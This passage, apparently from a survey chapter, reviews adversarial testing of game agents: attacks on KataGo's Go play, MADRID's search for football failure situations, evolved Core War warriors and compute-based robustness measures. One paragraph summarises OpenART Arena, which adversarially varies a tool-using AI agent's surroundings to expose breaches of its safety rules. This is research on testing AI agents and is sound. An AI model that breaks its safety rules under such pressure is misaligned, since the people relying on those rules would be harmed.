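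Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a more hopeful result with a network that alternates the two kinds of layer. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the ring attack's chance of success fell from 70.44% against an ordinary network to 23.91% against the new one, which also played better in general. But the 24 games are a fixed set of test positions from an adversary trained against KataGo. The experiences of KataGo's developer and of Tseng and colleagues suggest that an adversary trained against the new network would succeed considerably more often.

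### Searching for situations instead of training an opponent

A search for an agent's weaknesses can look for new situations instead of producing a new player. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) presents MADRID, which looks for football situations that the eleven-a-side agent TiZero handles badly. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas and stores one situation for each combination of ball area and reference policy. The reference policies include simple scripted bots and versions of TiZero from earlier in its training. In each step, MADRID slightly alters a stored situation and estimates TiZero's regret in the altered version, using the reference policy to judge what was achievable. If the regret is higher than in the stored situation, the altered version replaces it.

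Sorting by ball position keeps the search from returning the same mistake repeatedly, which was a problem with the Go adversaries. The MADRID paper describes 11 kinds of error. Sometimes TiZero's players shot at their own goal, the player with the ball sprinted back and forth pointlessly, or the whole team ran the wrong way to defend and left a single attacker without support. Against the scripted bots, the most common error was hesitating before shooting until a defender or the goalkeeper took the ball.

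MADRID's search takes much less compute than the attacks on KataGo because it needs no training, and Samvelyan uses it to diagnose a finished agent. Its results are weaker evidence of how an agent would fail in play, because MADRID can place the players and the ball anywhere, while the Go adversary has to reach the fatal position from an empty board against KataGo's resistance. An own goal from an arranged position shows that a flaw exists, but not whether any team could force TiZero into that position during a match. The search also misses weaknesses that none of the reference policies can exploit, because these do not register as regret.

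MADRID searches over starting situations, so a new environment can be adversarial too if the search that produces it responds to the agent's behavior. The same is true of OpenART, a system for testing whether AI agents that use software tools follow their safety rules. In *OpenART Arena*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the agent's task and safety rules fixed but change the surroundings it sees each round, based on its earlier behavior. This exposed more failures than changing only the agent's instructions, and the difference grew as the scenarios became more complex. A fixed collection of the same scenarios, however large, would be a procedural test.

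### Evolving programs for Core War

Researchers can compare the two kinds of test within Core War, a programming game from 1984. Each player writes a short program, called a warrior, in a simple machine language. A simulator loads the warriors into a shared memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and runs them in turn, one instruction at a time. Warriors can overwrite any cell, including each other's code, and a warrior loses when all its processes have crashed. Some warriors scatter harmful instructions across the memory, some copy themselves, and others scan for the enemy before attacking.

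In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4.1 mini write and modify warriors, and kept the better ones. A warrior scores by staying alive and by outlasting others. With two warriors, two points are spread evenly over the length of the battle, and the warriors still alive at each moment split that moment's points. If one warrior crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5.

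In their first experiment, they took 294 warriors written by people and evolved a separate specialist against each one.

| Warriors from the language model | Human warriors beaten |
|---|---|
| One warrior, written without any evolution | 1.7% on average |
| Best of eight attempts, all winners counted together | 22.1% |
| Evolved specialists, all counted together | 89.1% (96.3% with ties) |
| One evolved specialist | 27.9% on average, including ties |

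The specialists roughly approximate best responses. For almost 90% of the human warriors, the search produced at least one program that beats them, though that program may have been evolved against a different warrior. Yet a typical specialist lost to most of the other human warriors, as the Go adversary lost to amateurs.

The method's name comes from the second experiment and refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. In each round, the system evolves a warrior to do well in a battle that includes the champions of earlier rounds. Kumar and colleagues ran this 96 times, each time starting from a different human warrior, and measured what share of 317 human warriors the champions could beat or tie without having trained against them. On average, this share rose over the rounds. One champion they gave as an example beat 80.13% of the human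 warriors and beat or tied 84.54%.

Keeping old opponents helped here, as it did in earlier work on coevolution. When each round included only the latest champion, many rock-paper-scissors cycles appeared among the champions. Including up to ten earlier champions cut the number by 77%. Champions from different runs also became more alike in how they fared against the human warriors, although their code did not. Kumar and colleagues compare this with eyes, which mammals and insects evolved independently, but they add that the pressure toward similarity is weak and shows up only in the statistics of many runs.

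This is good evidence that adversarial training can produce generally strong players. But the supporting score is an average over a fixed pool of 317 warriors, and a champion that beats 80% of them could still have a flaw that a new specialist would exploit. The first experiment suggests this is likely, because the same small language model could write a counter to nearly nine in ten of the human warriors.

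### What the searcher can spend

For Go or football, a published worst-case score is only the lowest that a particular search has found. If $W_B$ is the lowest score found with budget $B$, then

$$W_B(\pi) \ge W(\pi)$$

and a larger budget can only lower it, provided that the searcher keeps its best earlier opponents.

Some of the Go searches for an adversary made the defender look stronger than it was. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries of rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against their defenders. But the final adversary later beat every defender in the series, and Tseng and colleagues think the three weak adversaries had got stuck during training.

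The table of Go results also should not be read as a ranking of the defences. From May 2023 to May 2024, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% and then 75%, while KataGo's training on attack positions more than doubled. This training probably did not make KataGo easier to beat. The three adversaries had different training schedules and used 3,378, 4,476 and 3,671 GPU-days of compute (days of work by one graphics processor). The last adversary had a higher win rate than its predecessor despite using less compute, so both the amount and the quality of the search for attacks varied between tests.

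Tseng and colleagues propose to report the cost of the search instead of hiding it. They define the training-compute robustness of a Go program $\pi$ at level $p$ as the smallest amount of computing with which anyone could train an opponent that beats it at least a fraction $1-p$ of the time:

$$C_p(\pi) = \min\{\text{compute to train } \sigma \;:\; \Pr(\sigma \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1-p\}$$

The opponent may not use more compute per move than $\pi$. At $p=0.5$, training the opponent never requires more compute than training $\pi$ did, because an equally good copy would win half the games. Dividing the opponent's training compute by the program's gives a ratio between 0 and 1, so programs of different sizes can be compared. This ratio is at most 0.10 for KataGo in 2022 at 4,096 visits, and at most 0.26 for the defender after nine rounds.

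These figures are only upper limits, because someone may find an attack that takes less compute, so the defender's higher limit does not prove that it is harder to beat. How hard a program is to beat also depends on how much it looks ahead. The adversary that beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The transformer's adversary was trained starting from the original adversary, so the 467% in the table includes all the compute used to train the original. The additional training took about 410 GPU-days, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer, which is still a fair amount for an attack.

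The budget matters to the defender too. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. A developer who wants to defend a program by finding all the possible attacks has to spend most of the computing on the search.

### What opponents leave out

POET's designers left out opponents because they doubted that competition in a fixed setting was enough for open-ended learning. Later evidence partly supports them. Hide-and-seek probably had nothing more to offer after its sixth stage, and every adversary in the nine rounds of Go exploited a ring of stones. An opponent that searches for weaknesses also tends to settle on the first one that works. A program that varies the rules, as GENSTRAT's does, can test abilities that Go never requires. GENSTRAT's ranking of language models also held up in other kinds of games.

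This objection is about what produces new abilities, so an opponent is still just as valuable as a test, though the objection does limit what the test covers. Training an adversary to beat a Go program measures how hard that program is to beat at Go. Even if the program held up well, that would give no reason to expect the same resilience at bargaining or in a card game.

When they designed XLand's percentiles, Stooke and colleagues pointed out that a worst-case, or minimum, score gives no sense of progress. Suppose three versions of an agent win 10, 50 and 99 of 100 games and lose the rest. Their averages are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.99, but all three minimums are 0, so a developer who watched only the minimum would see no improvement and get no guidance about what to change next. A minimum over opponents has the same problem. Some opponent beats a Go beginner every time, and some opponent beats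 KataGo nearly every time, so both end up near the bottom of the scale even though years of progress separate them.

Measuring how hard it is to find the winning opponent restores some of this information, because any club player can beat the beginner, while finding an adversary that beats KataGo took more than 2,000 GPU-days. XLand's percentiles are another compromise, since they take the minimum over the available co-players but not over the games.

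Marta Garnelo and colleagues, who study populations of game-playing agents, treat finding better agents and evaluating them better as one problem. In a game of strategy, a stronger player is also a harder test for the others, and a harder test shows which players to develop further. Digital Red Queen works this way, since each champion becomes one of the opponents used to test the next warrior. The nine rounds of attack and defence worked the same way.

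The Go experiment also shows why training and testing still need some separation: an adversary that a defender has trained against is a poor test of it. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two further adversaries that had never played the intermediate defenders, and both won most of their games against the final defender at 512 visits. The adversaries from the first eight rounds, which the final defender had trained against, lost to it.
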